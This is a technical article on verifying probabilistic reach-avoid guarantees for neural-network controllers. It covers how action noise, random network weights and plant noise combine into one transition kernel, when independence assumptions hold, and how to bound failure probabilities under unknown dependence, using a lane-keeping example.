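# Combining Controller Randomness and Plant Noise in Reach-Avoid Probability Bounds

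## The control loop, its three sources of chance, and what a reach-avoid bound states

The plant is the physical system being controlled, such as a car, a drone or a building's heating. A controller measures the plant's state at regular intervals and responds to each measurement with an action. Increasingly, the controller is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, in which the network learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. Gusts and uneven friction disturb the plant, and the controller may have randomness of its own, so any assurance about the whole system has to be stated as a probability. The reach-avoid problem is to determine how likely the system is to reach a set of desired states within a given time without first entering a set of forbidden ones. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid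 Guarantees*, illustrate it with a self-driving car that must get to its destination without leaving the permitted lanes.

A reach-avoid bound applies to a whole run, so checking single decisions is not enough. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) points out that a policy can be robust at every step and still violate safety over a long run, because errors compound. The risk of a chance failure also accumulates. A system that stays safe with probability 0.99 at each step, independently of the other steps, stays safe for 100 steps with a probability of only about 0.37.

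### One step of the loop

Time advances in steps k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The state xₖ collects the quantities that matter for what happens next, such as position and speed. At each step the policy, which is the controller's rule for choosing, turns the state into an action uₖ. A random disturbance wₖ acts on the plant at the same time, and the plant moves to its next state:

xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ, wₖ)

Žikelić and colleagues start from this equation, as do Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2026) in *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems*. The function f is deterministic, so the state, the action and the disturbance w together determine the next state, and all of the plant's randomness comes from w.

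In both works, the disturbance at each step is an independent draw from the same distribution. When the policy depends only on the present state, the sequence of states is therefore a Markov process, meaning that once the present state is known, past states don't help predict future ones. The step-by-step probability calculations that follow all depend on this property.

### Where chance enters

A stochastic policy maps each state to a probability distribution over actions and samples from it, so the same state can produce different actions. For example, if a pillar is directly in a wheeled robot's path and left and right are equally good, a policy that picks a side at random gets past, but one that averages the two drives into the pillar. Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, mention breaking symmetries as one use of stochastic policies,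 along with handling adversarial settings and balancing exploration and exploitation during learning. The random part of a sampled action is the action noise, written a. For a continuous action such as a steering angle, it is often a normally distributed deviation from a mean that the network computes.

The network's weights can also be random. A Bayesian neural network (BNN) has a probability distribution over its weights θ instead of fixed values. Training starts from a prior distribution and uses the data to turn it into a posterior, which gives more probability to weights that explain the data well. Suppose a steering network has learned from a few hours of driving on dry roads. Many weight settings fit those recordings about equally well but may produce different steering angles on a wet bend. The spread of the posterior reflects these differences. Nobody can compute the posterior exactly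 for networks of realistic size, so Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks*, approximate it in two ways, with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which produces a collection of sampled weight vectors, and with variational inference, which fits a Gaussian distribution. They note that their guarantees hold for the particular posterior in use, so a different approximation gives a different probability.

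The remaining source of chance is plant noise, written w. In 2008 Abate, Prandini and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Reachability and Safety for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, modelled the heating of several rooms in which at most one heater may run at a time. A room's next temperature is its present temperature plus contributions from heat exchange with neighbouring rooms and the outside air, from the heater, and from a Gaussian disturbance that represents whatever the heat balance leaves out.

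Action noise is randomness in the command the controller issues, and plant noise is randomness in what happens after that. The heating model also allows for a switch that responds late or not at all to a command. This is plant noise, even though it looks like randomness in the action, because the controller issued a definite command and the equipment failed to carry it out.

Published methods tend to include only some of these sources. Mazouz and colleagues model plant noise but use a deterministic controller. Bacci and Parker use a stochastic policy but choose to model the plant as deterministic. Wicker and colleagues combine random weights with additive Gaussian noise, but their BNN is a learned model of the plant, and their policy is deterministic.

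### The reach-avoid probability

Let G be the goal set and D the unsafe set, with no state in both, and let the horizon N be the number of steps allowed. A run succeeds if it enters G at some step up to N and has not been in D before. From a starting state x, the reach-avoid probability is

P(x) = Pr[ xₖ ∈ G for some k ≤ N, and xⱼ ∉ D for all j < k | x₀ = x ].

When the system may start anywhere in a given set, Mazouz and colleagues take the infimum of P(x) over that set, which gives a single worst-case probability.

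Under this definition, only what happens up to the first visit to the goal counts, so a drone that touches its landing pad at step 6 and drifts into a fence at step 8 has succeeded. Summers and Lygeros (2010), in *Verification of discrete time stochastic hybrid systems*, treat both this definition, in which the system must hit the target at some point during the horizon and avoid the unsafe set until then, and a second one that takes later steps into account. The second requires the system to be in the target at the final step, having avoided the unsafe set at every step before. Žikelić and colleagues use a version without a time limit, as does *Sufficient and Necessary Continuous Barrier-like Conditions for Discrete-Time Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* (2026). Here the horizon is finite and the first visit counts, unless the text says otherwise.

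The formulation comes mainly from two earlier results. Abate and colleagues showed how to compute, working backwards in time, the probability that a controlled random system stays in a safe set throughout a finite horizon. Summers and Lygeros did the same for the problem in which the system must also reach a goal. Haesaert, Babuska and Abate (2014) cite both when they restate the recursion in *Sampling-based Approximations with Quantitative Performance for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problem*.

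To derive it, write Vₖ(x) for the probability of success from state x with k steps left. Then:

- Vₖ(x) = 1 if x is in G, because the run has already succeeded;
- Vₖ(x) = 0 if x is in D, because it has already failed;
- V₀(x) = 0 if x is in neither set, because no time is left;
- Vₖ(x) = E[ Vₖ₋₁(x′) | x ] if x is in neither set and k is at least 1, where x′ is the next state.

Only the expectation needs justification. While the run is undecided, its success depends on what happens from the next state x′ onwards. Given x′, the probability of success is Vₖ₋₁(x′), because by the Markov property how the system reached x′ does not matter. By the law of total probability, the probability of success from the current state is the average of Vₖ₋₁(x′) over all possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. Starting from V₀ and applying the rule N times gives the value with N steps left, which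 is P(x).

The average is taken over the closed-loop kernel, which is the distribution of the next state given the present one, after averaging over weights, action noise and plant noise. As long as the controller draws new weights at each step, these random sources enter the recursion only through this kernel.

Haesaert and colleagues write the same probability as the expectation of a sum of products, one for each step j. Each product equals 1 if xⱼ is in the goal and all earlier states were outside both the goal and the unsafe set, and 0 otherwise. Only the first step that reaches the goal can meet this condition, so the sum is 1 for a run that succeeds and 0 for a run that fails. Its expectation is therefore the success probability.

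To illustrate the recursion, suppose that at each step a system in a waiting state moves to the goal with probability 0.7, moves to the unsafe set with probability 0.1, and otherwise stays where it is. The value is 0.7 with one step left, 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.84 with two, and 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.84 = 0.868 with three. The remaining 0.132 is the probability of failure, which consists of 0.124 for runs that enter the unsafe set and 0.008 for runs that are still waiting when time expires.

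### Bounds and estimates

With a neural controller on a continuous state space, the expectation becomes an integral, which the recursion requires at every state and step. Haesaert and colleagues observe that an exact solution is rarely available, and Wicker and colleagues say the same of BNN models. The goal of verification is therefore to bound the probability, and it matters whether the bound is lower or upper.

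Suppose the system must succeed with probability at least p. A proven lower bound L on P(x) establishes this if L is at least p. An upper bound can only refute the requirement, by falling below p, since a system with an upper bound of 0.99 could still have a true success probability of 0.4. If running out of time counts as failure, every run either succeeds or fails, so a lower bound of L on success is equivalent to an upper bound of 1 − L on failure. Bacci and Parker study policies that only have to avoid failure states for k steps, and prove an upper bound on the probability of reaching one in that time.

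The recursion suits lower bounds because expectation preserves order. If a function is at or below Vₖ₋₁ at every state, its expected value at the next state is at or below that of Vₖ₋₁, and so at or below Vₖ wherever the run is undecided. A method can therefore replace the exact value at every step with a simpler function that never exceeds it. Wicker and colleagues use functions that are constant on each cell of a partition of the state space, and Mazouz and colleagues use polynomials.

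Restricting the controller also gives a lower bound. For linear systems, *Scalable Underapproximation for the Stochastic Reach-Avoid Problem for High-Dimensional LTI Systems* (2017) considers action sequences fixed in advance. A controller with feedback could ignore its measurements and apply the same sequence, so the best probability with feedback is at least as high. This bound applies to the best controller and may not hold for a particular one that is already trained.

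A proved lower bound is less useful the further it falls below the true probability. This gap is the conservatism of the method, and it can be large, because zero is a valid lower bound for every system.

To estimate the probability instead, an engineer simulates the loop many times from a chosen start, drawing the random quantities from their distributions, and reports the fraction of runs that succeed. This fraction approaches the true probability as the number of runs grows, but with finitely many runs it may be too high or too low. Haesaert and colleagues distinguish numerical schemes whose error never exceeds a stated Δ from sampling schemes whose error exceeds Δ with probability at most δ. For plain simulation, Hoeffding's inequality shows that ln(2/δ) / (2Δ²) runs are enough for the sampling guarantee. About 26,500 runs are enough for an error of at most 0.01 with 99 percent confidence.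 *Voronoi Partition-based Scenario Reduction for Fast Sampling-based Stochastic Reachability Computation* (2018) likewise derives how many disturbance samples are enough for a chosen error and confidence, in a scheme that also optimises the controller.

Subtracting Δ from the estimate gives a lower limit, but an unlucky batch of simulations can push that limit above the true probability, a risk that a proved bound avoids. The difference matters most when failures are rare. An engineer needs about three million runs without a failure to claim, with 95 percent confidence, that the probability of failure is below one in a million. Those runs cover only one starting state, while a proved bound usually covers a whole region of them. Proving bounds on rare events is also hard. Marzari and colleagues list rare events over long horizons among the field's open problems, and write that worst-case methods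 either miss them or greatly overstate them.

Sampling has some advantages over proof. Haesaert and colleagues report that their sample-based error bounds are generally tighter than the ones that hold with certainty, and that schemes that partition the state space scale poorly with its dimension. Simulation is also the obvious way to find out how conservative a proved bound is. If 97 percent of a large number of simulated runs succeed and the proved bound is 0.60, most of the gap between the bound and 1 comes from the method of proof rather than the system. Both figures assume the model is correct, so if real gusts are stronger than the distribution of w allows, both are wrong.

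### A running example

A system with one state variable is enough to compare the methods. Let x be the sideways offset of a vehicle from the middle of its lane, in arbitrary units, with

x′ = x + u + w  and  u = −x + a.

The action noise a and the plant noise w are both normal with mean 0, with standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.4 respectively. Both are drawn anew at each step, independently of each other and of the past. The controller's weights are fixed for now. The vehicle is safe while |x| is at most 1.5. It starts in a safe state, and the horizon is 10 steps.

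Substituting the action into the first equation gives x′ = a + w. The controller cancels the old state, so each new state consists of fresh noise, with no deviation carried over from the previous step. Real vehicles do not behave this way, but the simplification makes it easy to calculate the true probability and therefore exactly how conservative any bound is.

The example has no goal, so a run only has to stay safe for the whole horizon. Abate and colleagues solved this avoid half of the reach-avoid problem. Their recursion counts a run as successful if it is still safe when time expires, so the value with no steps left is 1 on the safe set. With steps remaining, the value on the safe set is the expected value at the next state. The value on the unsafe set is always 0. They also give a recursion for the probability of entering the unsafe set, and prove that the two values sum to 1 at every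 state and step. Summers and Lygeros's version with a target at the final step gives the same problem if the target is the entire safe set.

A normal distribution is unbounded, so however small the standard deviations are, some combination of a and w would push the vehicle out of its lane. The probability of staying safe is therefore below 1. A worst-case analysis requires safety for every noise value in a bounded set, so it must account separately for the noise outside that set.

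## One transition probability from three random sources

The backward recursion needs the distribution of the next state given the current state. The controller gives only a distribution over actions, and the plant gives a distribution over next states for each action.

Both are stochastic kernels. *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (Mallik and Žikelić, 2026) states the two conditions that a plant kernel must satisfy. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a model in which the distribution of the next state depends on the present state and the chosen action.) First, for every state and action, the kernel must give a probability distribution over next states. Second, for every set of next states, the probability of landing in it must be a measurable function of the state and action, which roughly means a function regular enough to average. We need the second condition to average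 the plant's behaviour over a random action.

### Combining the policy with the plant

Write π(du | x) for the policy kernel and T(dx′ | x, u) for the plant kernel, where du and dx′ mark the quantity that is random. The plant kernel follows from the function f and the distribution of w. For any set S of states,

T(S | x, u) = Pr[ f(x, u, w) ∈ S ].

The product of the two kernels is the joint distribution of the action and the next state. The probability that the action lies in a set C and the next state in S is

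Pr[ u ∈ C, x′ ∈ S | x ] = ∫_C T(S | x, u) π(du | x).

With finitely many states and actions, this is ordinary multiplication: the probability of the action times the probability of the next state given that action. Feinstein, Kováčová and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process*, use that form. Letting C contain every action integrates the action out and leaves the closed-loop kernel:

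Q(S | x) = ∫ T(S | x, u) π(du | x).

Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2025), in *On the Feinberg-Piunovskiy Theorem and its extension to chattering policies*, define the kernel this way for general state spaces. A deterministic policy is the special case in which π puts all its probability on one action. *Distributionally Robust Control Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Safety and Reach-Avoid Specifications* (2025) includes a proof that such a policy is a valid kernel. The plant can instead be deterministic, as in *Convex computation of the maximum controlled invariant set for polynomial control systems* (2013), where a random policy alone turns it into a Markov process. Bacci and Parker have a deterministic plant and finitely many actions, so their integral is a sum, and the probability of a next state is the total probability of the actions that lead to it.

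*On the effect of perturbation of conditional probabilities in total variation* (2013) introduces the product of kernels as an extension of the usual product of two fixed distributions. In the usual product, the second distribution does not depend on the first draw, whereas the plant kernel changes with the action.

Suppose the robot in front of the pillar steers left or right with probability 0.5 each. Whichever side it picks, it gets past on that side with probability 0.98 and hits the pillar with probability 0.02. The probability that it steers left and passes on the left is 0.5 × 0.98 = 0.49. Multiplying the overall probability of steering left, 0.5, by the overall probability of passing on the left, 0.49, wrongly gives 0.245. Putting the average action into the plant kernel is also wrong, because it gives a collision probability near 1 instead of 0.02.

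### Adding random weights

In a BNN controller, each weight vector θ has its own policy kernel π_θ. If the controller draws new weights at each step from a distribution p, the closed-loop kernel gains an outer integral:

Q(S | x) = ∫ [ ∫ T(S | x, u) π_θ(du | x) ] p(dθ).

Wicker and colleagues average over weights in the same way, but their weights belong to the plant model. They state that their framework resamples the weights at every time step. If the controller keeps one draw for a whole run, this formula is correct for the first step, but repeating it gives the wrong distribution over runs.

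Averaging π_θ over the weights first, then putting the resulting stochastic policy into the plant kernel, gives the same Q. A BNN controller that redraws its weights is therefore equivalent to a single stochastic policy, provided that the weights affect the plant only through the action. A normal distribution may describe the averaged policy badly. For example, if half the probability is on weights that steer to about −1 and half on weights that steer to about +1, the action distribution has two peaks.

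### Order of integration and whole trajectories

When the action noise and the plant noise are independent, one can average over either of them first, by Fubini's theorem. The theorem requires the integrand to be jointly measurable in the two noises and its absolute value to have a finite average. The values in the reach-avoid recursion lie between 0 and 1, so they always meet the second requirement.

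The order of integration can make a large difference to the computation. Wicker and colleagues start from a density for the next state that already averages over the weights and has no closed form. They use Fubini's theorem to move the integral over the weights to the outside. The inner integral is then the probability of a region under a normal distribution centred on the output of one particular network. For a box-shaped region, this is a product of standard normal probabilities. They can switch the order because the plant noise has a density, so the integral over next states is taken over ordinary volume, which does not depend on the weights. With a general plant kernel, the integral over next states has to stay inside the integral over actions, because T(dx′ | x, u) is defined only once u is fixed.

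For a run of N steps from x₀, repeated multiplication gives the distribution over trajectories:

Q(dx₁ | x₀) Q(dx₂ | x₁) … Q(dx_N | x_{N−1}).

With infinitely many steps there is no last factor, so the construction needs the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem. By this theorem, a starting distribution and a kernel for each step determine exactly one probability distribution over infinite trajectories whose step-by-step conditional probabilities match the kernels. In the version that *On the effect of perturbation of conditional probabilities in total variation* quotes, each kernel may depend on the whole history. The finite-horizon problem does not need the theorem, but the problem without a time limit, which Žikelić and colleagues study, needs it to define the probability of eventually reaching the goal.

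The same work bounds the error from using a slightly wrong kernel. Suppose that, from every state, the probabilities two kernels assign to any set differ by at most ε. On ordinary state spaces, the probabilities they assign to any event over N steps from the same start then differ by at most 1 − (1 − ε)^N. For ε = 0.001 and N = 10, this bound is just under 0.01.

All of this requires measurability. The goal and unsafe sets must be Borel sets, which include every interval, box and ball, and any set built from these by countably many unions, intersections and complements. The function f must be measurable, and the policy's action probabilities must vary measurably with the state. Continuous functions are measurable, as are functions that switch between finitely many continuous formulas across ordinary boundaries, so standard neural networks meet the requirement.

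A policy assembled from infinitely many separate choices may not be measurable. Mallik and Žikelić point this out for strategies chosen separately for each value of an unknown parameter. With random weights, the policy likewise has to be measurable in x and θ together. A network with continuous activation functions meets this requirement because its output is continuous in its inputs and weights jointly.

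### Stacking the noises into one disturbance

Many verification theorems assume a deterministic policy. Žikelić and colleagues make this assumption, and Mallik and Žikelić exclude strategies that randomise between actions. Such theorems can still cover a stochastic policy if we treat its randomness as part of the disturbance.

Heess, Wayne and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Continuous Control Policies by Stochastic Value Gradients*, rewrote both the policy and the plant as deterministic functions of separate noise variables. Their purpose was to compute gradients for training, but the same rewriting serves verification. Suppose the network outputs a mean μ_θ(x) and a standard deviation σ_θ(x), and the controller samples a normal action. The action noise is then a = σ_θ(x) ξ, where ξ is a standard normal number. Stacking the random quantities into one vector z = (θ, ξ, w) gives

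x′ = F(x, z) = f(x, μ_θ(x) + σ_θ(x) ξ, w).

Here F is deterministic and z is the only random input, so this is a plant with noise and no randomness in the controller. With fixed weights, one can also describe the system as a policy that deterministically outputs the pair (μ(x), σ(x)) and an enlarged plant that does the sampling.

Any stochastic policy on an ordinary action space can be written as a function of the state and one uniform random number between 0 and 1. This follows from a lemma about probability kernels that *Random replacements in Pólya urns with infinitely many colours* (2017) takes from the probability literature. *Generalized Engression Models* (2026) gives a version with a normal random number and notes that the function is measurable but may not be continuous. For example, a policy that steers left with probability p(x) can steer left when the uniform number is below p(x)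 and right otherwise, so the action jumps as the number crosses p(x).

For the stacked system to be equivalent to the original, z must have the same distribution at every step, whatever the state and the past. Any dependence on the state has to go into F, as σ_θ(x) does above. z also cannot include weights that stay fixed during a run, because its draws at different steps would share them. Mallik and Žikelić handle fixed parameters by adding them to the state and carrying them forward unchanged. Within a single step, the components of z may depend on one another as long as the calculation uses their joint distribution, which is the product of their separate distributions only if they are independent.

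The enlarged system must also satisfy the theorem's other assumptions. Žikelić and colleagues require a compact state space, meaning one that is bounded and contains its boundary. They also require f to be Lipschitz continuous, so that a change in the inputs changes the output by at most a fixed multiple of that change. The jump in the left-or-right policy violates this condition. A normal policy can violate it too, because the effect of a small change in σ is proportional to ξ, which has no upper limit. Truncating ξ solves this, but the analysis must then account for the probability that truncation removes.

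Normal plant noise can also push the state out of any bounded set. In the lane example, moving any next state beyond ±2 to the nearest point of [−2, 2] keeps the state bounded. This does not change the probability of staying safe, because the vehicle has already left its lane at ±1.5.

### The additive Gaussian case

If the plant is linear and both noises are normal, the closed-loop kernel has an explicit formula. Let x′ = Ax + Bu + w, where the input matrix B converts an action into a change of state, and let u = −Kx + a. Then

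x′ = (A − BK)x + Ba + w.

Zhu, Gao and Li (2026), in *Wasserstein Policy Gradient for Entropy-Regularized Linear-Quadratic Control*, study this system with action noise that is independent of the plant noise. If Σa and Σw are the covariance matrices of a and w, the combined noise Ba + w has covariance

B Σa Bᵀ + Σw.

This follows from expanding the average of (Ba + w)(Ba + w)ᵀ into four terms. Two of them are BΣaBᵀ and Σw. The two cross terms are zero because the noises a and w are independent and have mean zero.

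This derivation does not require normal distributions, and Zhu and colleagues allow a non-normal plant disturbance. But a covariance alone does not determine the probability of leaving a safe set. If a and w are independent and normal, their combination is also normal, so the closed-loop kernel is a normal distribution with mean (A − BK)x and the covariance above.

The matrix B also determines the directions in which action noise can move the state. Suppose the state consists of position and speed, and an acceleration u during one time step adds 0.5u to the position and u to the speed. Action noise with variance 0.09 then adds a variance of 0.0225 to the position and 0.09 to the speed. These contributions are perfectly correlated because the same random number causes both, so scatter in any other direction has to come from the plant.

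Normal policies also have theoretical support. Zhu and colleagues prove that the best policy for a quadratic cost with a bonus for randomness is normal. Its mean is linear in the state, and its covariance is constant and proportional to the weight on the bonus, called the temperature. Halving the temperature therefore halves BΣaBᵀ and does not change Σw.

In the lane example, A, B and K are all 1, so A − BK is zero and x′ = a + w. The combined variance is 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25, so the standard deviation is 0.5. The edge of the lane, at 1.5, is three standard deviations from the middle, so the vehicle is safe after one step with probability 0.9973. This probability is the same from every safe state, so each step of the recursion multiplies the value by 0.9973. The exact probability of staying safe for ten steps is 0.9973¹⁰ = 0.973, and the probability of failure is about 0.027.

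Analysing the noises separately would greatly underestimate the failure probability. With plant noise alone, the edge is 3.75 standard deviations away and the ten-step failure probability is about 0.0018. With action noise alone, that probability is about 0.000006. The two add up to only about a fifteenth of the true probability, because most failures happen when a and w push in the same direction and neither is extreme enough to cause failure alone.

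Random weights can make the spread of the next state depend on the current state. Suppose the controller draws its gain θ at each step from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1, independently of a and w, so u = −θx + a. Then x′ = (1 − θ)x + a + w, with variance 0.25 + 0.01x². The uncertain gain has no effect in the middle of the lane, but at the edge it raises the standard deviation to 0.522. The one-step safety probability falls from 0.9973 in the middle to 0.9959 at the edge, so the ten-step probability lies between 0.960 and 0.973 from any safe start.

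### When the covariances no longer add

The sum rule applies only when the action enters the plant linearly. Suppose x′ = u² + w, where u = m + a and a has standard deviation σ. The variance of u² is 4m²σ² + 2σ⁴, but replacing the square with its tangent at m gives only the first term. At m = 0 the tangent is flat, so under this approximation action noise has no effect. With σ = 0.3, the noise adds 0.0162 to the variance and 0.09 to the mean. Its contribution, a², is also never negative, so the next state is not normal.

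Plant noise can also depend on the action. Heess and colleagues allow for this in their plant models and mention it as a property of biological actuators. For example, a slipping wheel can be modeled as x′ = x + (1 + w)u, with u = m + a. If the standard deviations of a and w are 0.3 and 0.4, the variance of x′ is 0.1044 + 0.16m². The plant's contribution grows with the size of the command, so no single Σw can represent it.

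Clipping is the most common case, because real actuators have limits. Suppose the steering in the lane example clips every action to the range from −1 to 1. In the middle of the lane, it clips less than once in a thousand steps. At x = 1.5, the mean command is −1.5, and the steering applies exactly −1 about 95 percent of the time. The standard deviation of the applied action falls from 0.3 to about 0.04, and the variance of the next state falls from 0.25 to about 0.16.

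Even so, the probability of leaving the lane at the next step rises from 0.0027 to 0.0068. The steering can no longer bring the vehicle back to the middle, so the mean of the next state is about 0.51 instead of 0. Correcting the mean but keeping the old standard deviation of 0.5 gives 0.023, more than three times the correct value.

With limits of ±3, the sum rule would be accurate enough for almost any purpose. The probability of clipping is below three in ten million from every safe state, so the clipped and unclipped kernels cannot differ by more than that. By the bound on kernel errors, ignoring the limits changes the ten-step probability by at most about three in a million. With limits of ±1, one cannot ignore the limits and has to evaluate or bound the integral numerically across the lane.

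## When the sources may be treated as independent

The closed-loop kernel combines distributions for the action noise and the plant noise, and it uses the same combination every time the system returns to a state. This is correct only under certain independence assumptions. If they fail, a bound can be wrong even when each distribution is correct on its own.

### What the kernel assumes

Call everything that happened before step k the past. If the calculation uses one distribution for a and one for w, it assumes that, given the current state xₖ:

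- aₖ and wₖ are independent of each other;
- the pair (aₖ, wₖ) is independent of the past.

The second condition must hold for a and w jointly, not just for each separately. Suppose a and w push in the same direction whenever the last gust came from the left, and in opposite directions otherwise. Each noise can still be independent of the past, and over many runs the two can look independent of each other. Yet the direction of the last gust determines whether they will add up or cancel.

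The states form a Markov process if wₖ is independent of the past given xₖ and uₖ. The lecture notes *Dynamic Programming* show that the distribution of the next state then depends on the past only through xₖ and uₖ.

This argument still holds if the distribution of w depends on the action, as long as T(S | x, u) uses the distribution for that action. The first condition is therefore a convenience that allows a single distribution of w for all actions. Some systems satisfy it by design, such as Tetris, an example from *Some simplifying structures*, where the next shape does not depend on the player's move.

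Many works assume more than the conditions above. *A Stability-Based Abstraction Framework for Reach-Avoid Control of Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2024) assumes that the noise at every step is drawn independently from one distribution, and writes the system as a stochastic kernel. *Sufficient and Necessary Continuous Barrier-like Conditions for Discrete-Time Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* makes the same assumption about the noise. This assumption rules out a crosswind that is stronger on a bridge than in a tunnel, which the conditions above allow as long as the state includes the vehicle's position.

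The components of an action also don't have to be independent of one another. In *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021) define a BNN policy's action distribution by drawing every weight independently. Components such as steering and braking still depend on each other, because both are computed using the same random weights.

### Independent at each step, correlated over a run

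Actions and disturbances can be correlated over a run even if they are independent given the state. In the lane example, the controller responds to the offset that the last gust helped to cause. Since xₖ₊₁ = aₖ + wₖ, the next action is uₖ₊₁ = −aₖ − wₖ + aₖ₊₁. Its correlation with wₖ is about −0.69, although all the noises are independent. The recursion already accounts for this feedback.

The noises themselves can also be correlated in pooled data. Suppose a vehicle spends half its time on exposed roads, where a large action noise and a large gust each occur with probability 0.2, independently. On sheltered roads neither occurs. Over all steps, each has probability 0.1, but they coincide with probability 0.02, twice the 0.01 expected if they were independent. If the state records which kind of road the vehicle is on, the kernel is still correct. An engineer testing for independence therefore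 has to compare steps with nearly the same state.

### Where the assumption fails

A sensor error can enter both noises. Suppose the vehicle in the lane example has a built-in lane assistant that makes small steering corrections, and the model counts these as plant noise. The assistant and the neural controller read the same camera, so an error in its reading pushes both in the same direction. If this error accounts for 0.04 of each noise's variance, with the totals still 0.09 and 0.16, the covariance is 0.04 and the variance of a + w is 0.33 instead of 0.25. The one-step failure probability rises from 0.27 to 0.90 percent. Checking each noise separately would not reveal the problem, because each still has the distribution assumed in the model.

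Adding the camera error to the state solves this problem, because a and w are independent given the error. The kernel calculation can include the error even though the controller cannot observe it, by writing the policy as a function of the true offset plus the error. A slowly drifting error must be in the state, but if the error is drawn independently at each step, treating it as a third noise and averaging over it within the step takes less computation.

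Wind that persists across steps is not independent of the past. In *Stochastic Control under Correlated Disturbances*, Farahvash and Tang mention the similar case of a road surface that changes smoothly under a moving vehicle, so that successive disturbances resemble each other. They adjust the backward recursion by conditioning on earlier disturbances as well as the present state. In one ten-step example, each disturbance has variance 1 and any two have covariance 0.9. A controller designed for independent disturbances had an expected cost of 17.04, where the cost penalises large states and actions. A controller that used past disturbances to predict the next one reduced this to 5.48.

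Adding one variable to the state is often enough. If the wind at each step is 0.9 times the previous wind plus fresh noise, only the previous wind needs to be added. *Dynamic Programming* handles delays the same way, adding the previous state and action to the current state when the next state also depends on them.

Persistence can matter a great deal or hardly at all, depending on the controller. In the lane example it does little harm, because deviations do not build up. It matters more if the controller removes only half the offset, so that x′ = 0.5x + a + w. With fresh wind at every step, the offset's standard deviation settles at 0.58, and the probability of being outside the lane at a given step is about 0.9 percent. With one wind value for the whole run, drawn from the same distribution, these figures rise to 0.87 and about 8.5 percent.

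If a simulator and a policy have their own random generators but start them from the same seed, they can produce identical sequences of standard normal numbers ξ, creating a dependence that exists only in the test. The lane example then has a = 0.3ξ and w = 0.4ξ, and the failure probability at each step is 3.2 percent. With the opposite sign convention for steering, the noises nearly cancel and the vehicle almost never fails. Adding a state variable is not a sensible repair here, because including the generator's internal state would make the model describe the faulty simulator instead of the vehicle. The solution is to use separate random streams, or a single stream from which the policy and the simulator take successive numbers.

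An unmodelled variable can also affect both noises. Suppose it rains during a tenth of all runs, and rain doubles both standard deviations because the camera image is worse and the tyres slip more. In the lane example, about 2.7 percent of dry runs and 76 percent of rainy runs then leave the lane within ten steps. A correlation check would miss this dependence, because the correlation between a and w is still zero when rain makes both noises larger without making them more likely to have the same sign.

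The engineer can fix this by adding the weather to the state if they can also specify how the weather starts and changes. Otherwise, they can prove a separate bound for each kind of weather and report the worst. Neither option helps with a variable nobody has thought of. If the controller draws its weights once and keeps them for a whole run, those weights are also a hidden variable, like the weather.

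A recurrent neural network policy stores a summary of earlier observations in a hidden state, so its action can depend on the past even when the plant's state is known. Adding the hidden state to the plant's state restores the Markov property, but it may add hundreds of dimensions. In *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Marzari and Marchesini (2026) note that methods which enclose the hidden states in intervals also include combinations that no real history produces. They prove that measuring the exact set of hidden states that lead to a bad action is #P-hard, or at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. Their method uses runs of the trained policy to learn which hidden states are feasible, then estimates by sampling how many of these lead to a bad action.

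### Bounds that hold under any dependence

If no repair is practical, one can still prove a bound from the separate distributions of a and w without assuming independence. For two events with probabilities p and q, the probability that at least one happens is at most p + q (the union bound), and the probability that both happen is between max(p + q − 1, 0) and min(p, q) (the Fréchet bounds).

In the lane example, choose a number s between 0 and 1.5 and split the margin into s for the action noise and 1.5 − s for the plant noise. If |a| is at most s and |w| is at most 1.5 − s, the vehicle stays in its lane. It can therefore leave only if at least one noise exceeds its share:

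P(|a + w| > 1.5) ≤ P(|a| > s) + P(|w| > 1.5 − s).

The lower Fréchet bound on the probability that both noises stay within their shares gives the same result. An equal split, with s = 0.75, gives a bound of 7.3 percent. The best split is near s = 0.67, where the two terms are about 2.6 and 3.7 percent and the bound is about 6.35 percent.

| Relation between a and w | Standard deviation of a + w | Probability of leaving the lane in one step |
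|---|---|---|
| Perfectly correlated, opposite directions | 0.10 | practically 0 |
| Independent | 0.50 | 0.27% |
| Jointly normal, correlation 0.5 | 0.61 | 1.4% |
| Perfectly correlated, same direction | 0.70 | 3.2% |
| Any dependence (upper bound) | not fixed | 6.35% |

Under independence, failure is rare because both noises seldom push hard in the same direction at once. Under perfect positive correlation they always push in the same direction, so their standard deviations add. This is the worst case for jointly normal noises, but some other kinds of dependence make failure even more likely. Perfect correlation pairs the largest a with the largest w, which sends the vehicle much further out than a failure requires. A more harmful dependence would spread the large values over more failures.

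One such arrangement pairs the largest 3.17 percent of action noises a, which are above about 0.56, with the largest 3.17 percent of plant noises w, which are above about 0.74. The pairing is in reverse order, so the largest a goes with the smallest w in the group. The smallest sum comes from a pair of about 0.67 and 0.83, which just reaches 1.5, and every other pair exceeds it. When the negative values are paired the same way, the vehicle leaves its lane with probability 6.35 percent. The bound from the best split is therefore exact for this dependence, and improving it requires some knowledge of how a and w are related.

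The mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov posed the general question of how much the distribution of a sum can vary when only the distributions of its two terms are fixed. Zhang and Richardson (2024), in *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables*, credit the first solutions to Makarov and Rüschendorf, who found them independently in 1982. Zhang and Richardson prove that the resulting bounds are always the best possible, although for some distributions no dependence between the terms reaches them exactly.

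Schneider (2011), in *Explicit Bounds for the Distribution Function of the Sum*, works out the case of two normal variables. If their standard deviations differ, the best split solves a quadratic equation. If they are equal, there is a closed formula. It implies that the bound on exceeding a limit above the mean is exactly twice the probability under perfect positive correlation. The lane example is close to this ratio, with a bound of 6.35 percent and a probability of 3.2 percent under perfect positive correlation.

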